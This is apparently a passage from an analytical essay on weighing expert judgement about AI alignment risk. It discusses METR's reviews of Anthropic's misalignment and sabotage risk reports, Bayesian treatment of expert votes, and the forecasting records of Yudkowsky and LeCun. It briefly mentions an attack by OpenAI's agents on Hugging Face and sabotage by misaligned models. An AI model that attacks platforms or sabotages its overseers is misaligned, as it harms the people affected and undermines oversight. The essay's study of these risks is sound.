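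The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why people might accept a bad alignment plan. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), he sorts research by how easily people can evaluate it. Some projects aim only to raise a score, and in ordinary experimental science other people can repeat the work. Conceptual research offers mostly arguments, and experts may go on disagreeing about whether a result is any good. If AI systems wrote thousands of conceptual papers on alignment, people might accept plausible but unsound ones along with the sound ones.

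Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to learn when to trust AI systems on the rest. This might help, but it needs some conceptual questions with known answers to practise on. In 2026, AI models produced mathematical proofs that few people could have followed quickly, and Lean checked them. But nobody has a program that checks whether a training method gives a system the right goals, so Leike's comparison with NP fails in the cases that Carlsmith worries about.

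### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the rating was correct for the models of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

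A reader who heard only that the company and its reviewers agreed would miss how soon such a judgement can expire. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 10 percent chance that it would try if it could, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would fail:

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 percent

If the next model is 60 percent likely to be able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 3 percent, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed an earlier claim of low risk that also rested partly on limited capabilities. The lack of a catastrophe since then is little evidence about alignment, because a weak model would not have caused one whether or not it was aligned.

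In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning that AI is automating AI research.

The reviewers' independence is also in question. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Still, METR's approval of Anthropic's arguments carries some information, because METR sometimes rejects them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. By then the tests had become too easy for the models, and Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its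 own staff. Gyges (2026) therefore goes too far in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* by concluding flatly that it is not.

Outsiders still can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, thinks companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publishing it would increase the value of expert agreement more than having more experts agree would.

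### Two votes of 80 to 20

Suppose 80 of 100 experts accept a claim about alignment. To convert this split into a likelihood ratio using the formula for the effective number of experts, the reader needs to supply each expert's accuracy and the correlation between their errors.

For a claim about current models, such as the result on o3, suppose each expert is right 80 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.1. The 100 experts then count as 100/10.9, or about 9.2. The margin of 60 votes in 100 shrinks to about 5.5 votes, and each vote multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4:

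4^5.5 ≈ 2,000

Now suppose the claim is that a method that works on today's models will also work on a superintelligent one. Each expert is right 60 percent of the time, and the correlation is 0.3 because they all extrapolate from the same few models. The 100 experts count as 3.3, the margin is just under 2 votes, and each vote multiplies the odds by 1.5:

1.5^1.95 ≈ 2.2

A reader who starts at even odds ends above 99.9 percent in the case of the current models and at 69 percent in the other, after an identical vote. Other inputs give these ratios:

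| Accuracy of each expert | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 55 | 15 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 110 | 12 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 9.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 100 and the 80 are counts, but the accuracies and correlations are guesses. For current models, researchers could replace these guesses with measurements if they predicted the results of experiments before anyone ran them, as social scientists did with replications. Nobody can do this for superintelligent systems, and we can't even be sure that accuracy is above 50 percent. If it is 45 percent and the correlation is 0.3, the vote has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and should slightly lower the reader's confidence.

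The figure of 2,000 is also too high, because the formula leaves out the chance that one flaw, such as an error in a test that everybody uses, misleads the whole field. Suppose this chance is 5 percent, and a misled field is as likely to vote 80 to 20 for the wrong answer as a sound field is for the right one. The ratio then can't exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19. Anyone who uses 2,000 has to believe that the chance of such a flaw is below one in 2,000. The ratio for the weaker vote only falls from 2.2 to about 2.0, because it was already far below 19.

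### Yudkowsky and LeCun

Yudkowsky and LeCun both hold views far from the middle of expert opinion, so the tests for dissenters apply to them even though the field has no consensus.

Yudkowsky is virtually certain that misaligned AI will kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, warns against deferring to him too much, because his forecasting record is at best mixed and he tends to state dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel's examples include Yudkowsky's predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team would be able to build AGI before 2010.

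Critics objected that the essay was unfair because it listed only failures, many of them old. Garfinkel replied that it is much clearer by now how the old examples turned out. That is a good reason to use old forecasts, but not to use only bad ones, since a list of failures can't give a failure rate any more than a list of overturned theories can. Garfinkel later wrote that a second version should either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. The essay's more modest point still holds, that someone can be an original thinker and see a danger early without being good at estimating its probability.

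Yudkowsky has since done better on at least one question with a fixed deadline. In 2022 Christiano gave about an 8 percent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky had given at least 16 percent. AI did reach it, which favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2. But this was a forecast about capabilities, and accuracy on those is only weak evidence of accuracy about alignment.

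LeCun's record on language models is poor. In a 2022 interview, he said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He has also argued that models that write one word at a time accumulate errors and so can't sustain long chains of reasoning, but in 2026 such models proved famous conjectures. These mistakes undermine one of his reasons for calm, that the current kind of AI will not get far. He also argues that engineers will design AI systems with objectives they can control and make them safe by gradual refinement, as they did with jet engines. This is the step-by-step view again, and his mistakes about language models don't refute it.

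LeCun deserves credit for making claims specific enough to be proven wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt but not where each molecule will go. Their argument is coherent, but it gives outsiders few predictions to check before the outcome arrives. LeCun and Yudkowsky also each have a stake in the answer. LeCun runs a company that is developing an alternative to language models, and Yudkowsky founded the institute that campaigns against building superintelligence.

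Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and thinks that Yudkowsky's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. The reader should move to 33 percent, not 99. If LeCun's opinion has the same ratio in the other direction, the reader returns to 20. An extreme probability is stronger evidence than a moderate one only if the person who states it has usually been right when this confident, and neither Yudkowsky nor LeCun has such a record. But the strength of their arguments, such as the point that developers can't test their methods on a system able to take over, doesn't depend on who makes them.

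### Acting on a weak consensus

The official deciding whether to lift the ban on superintelligence needed to be 90 percent confident, because success would bring a gain of 1 and failure a loss of 9. Suppose she starts at even odds and 80 of 100 alignment researchers then endorse a method. With the ratio of 2.2, her confidence rises to 69 percent, and lifting the ban has an expected value of 0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 9, or about −2.1. If she instead assumes that each researcher is right 80 percent of the time and keeps the correlation the same, the ratio is 15. Her confidence is then 94 percent and she should lift the ban, so her decision depends on how often each researcher is right, which nobody has measured.

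She would do better to pay for tests than to poll more researchers. For example, one team could hide a flaw in a model, and another could try to find it with the proposed method. Suppose a sound method passes such a test 90 percent of the time and an unsound one 30 percent. One pass raises her confidence that the method is sound from 69 to 87 percent, still below her 90 percent threshold, and a second, independent pass raises it to 95 percent. If failure would mean extinction, she might put the loss at 999 times the gain instead of 9 times, which would raise her threshold to 99.9 percent. If there is even a 5 percent chance of a flaw that misleads the whole field, no vote could raise her confidence from 50 percent to 99.9 percent.

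Keeping the ban may not be safe either. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence despite the ban, using a method with a 20 percent chance of working. Keeping the ban then has an expected value of 0.3 × (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 9), which is also −2.1. A larger loss from failure makes both options worse, so the official needs to know how well she can enforce the ban as well as how far to trust the researchers.

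Doubting the experts can't settle the matter for a reader, because it only returns her to her prior. Suppose she starts with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and gives the majority's opinion a likelihood ratio of 2.2. A warning from the majority would raise her estimate to about 20 percent, and a reassurance would lower it to about 5 percent. If she decides the majority's opinion is worthless, her estimate stays at 10 percent in both cases, so she is less worried than if she had trusted a warning but more worried than if she had trusted a reassurance.

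People who dismiss warnings about AI because nobody has tested them should therefore dismiss untested assurances too, and vice versa. They also can't assume that their own view is the default once they set the experts aside. Some people start from the many technologies that people feared and learned to manage, and others from what happened to less capable species when humans arrived. Both groups have to defend their choice of reference class. For the reader at 10 percent, a precaution whose possible gain is nine times its possible loss breaks even, so it would be worth taking after the warning but not after the reassurance.
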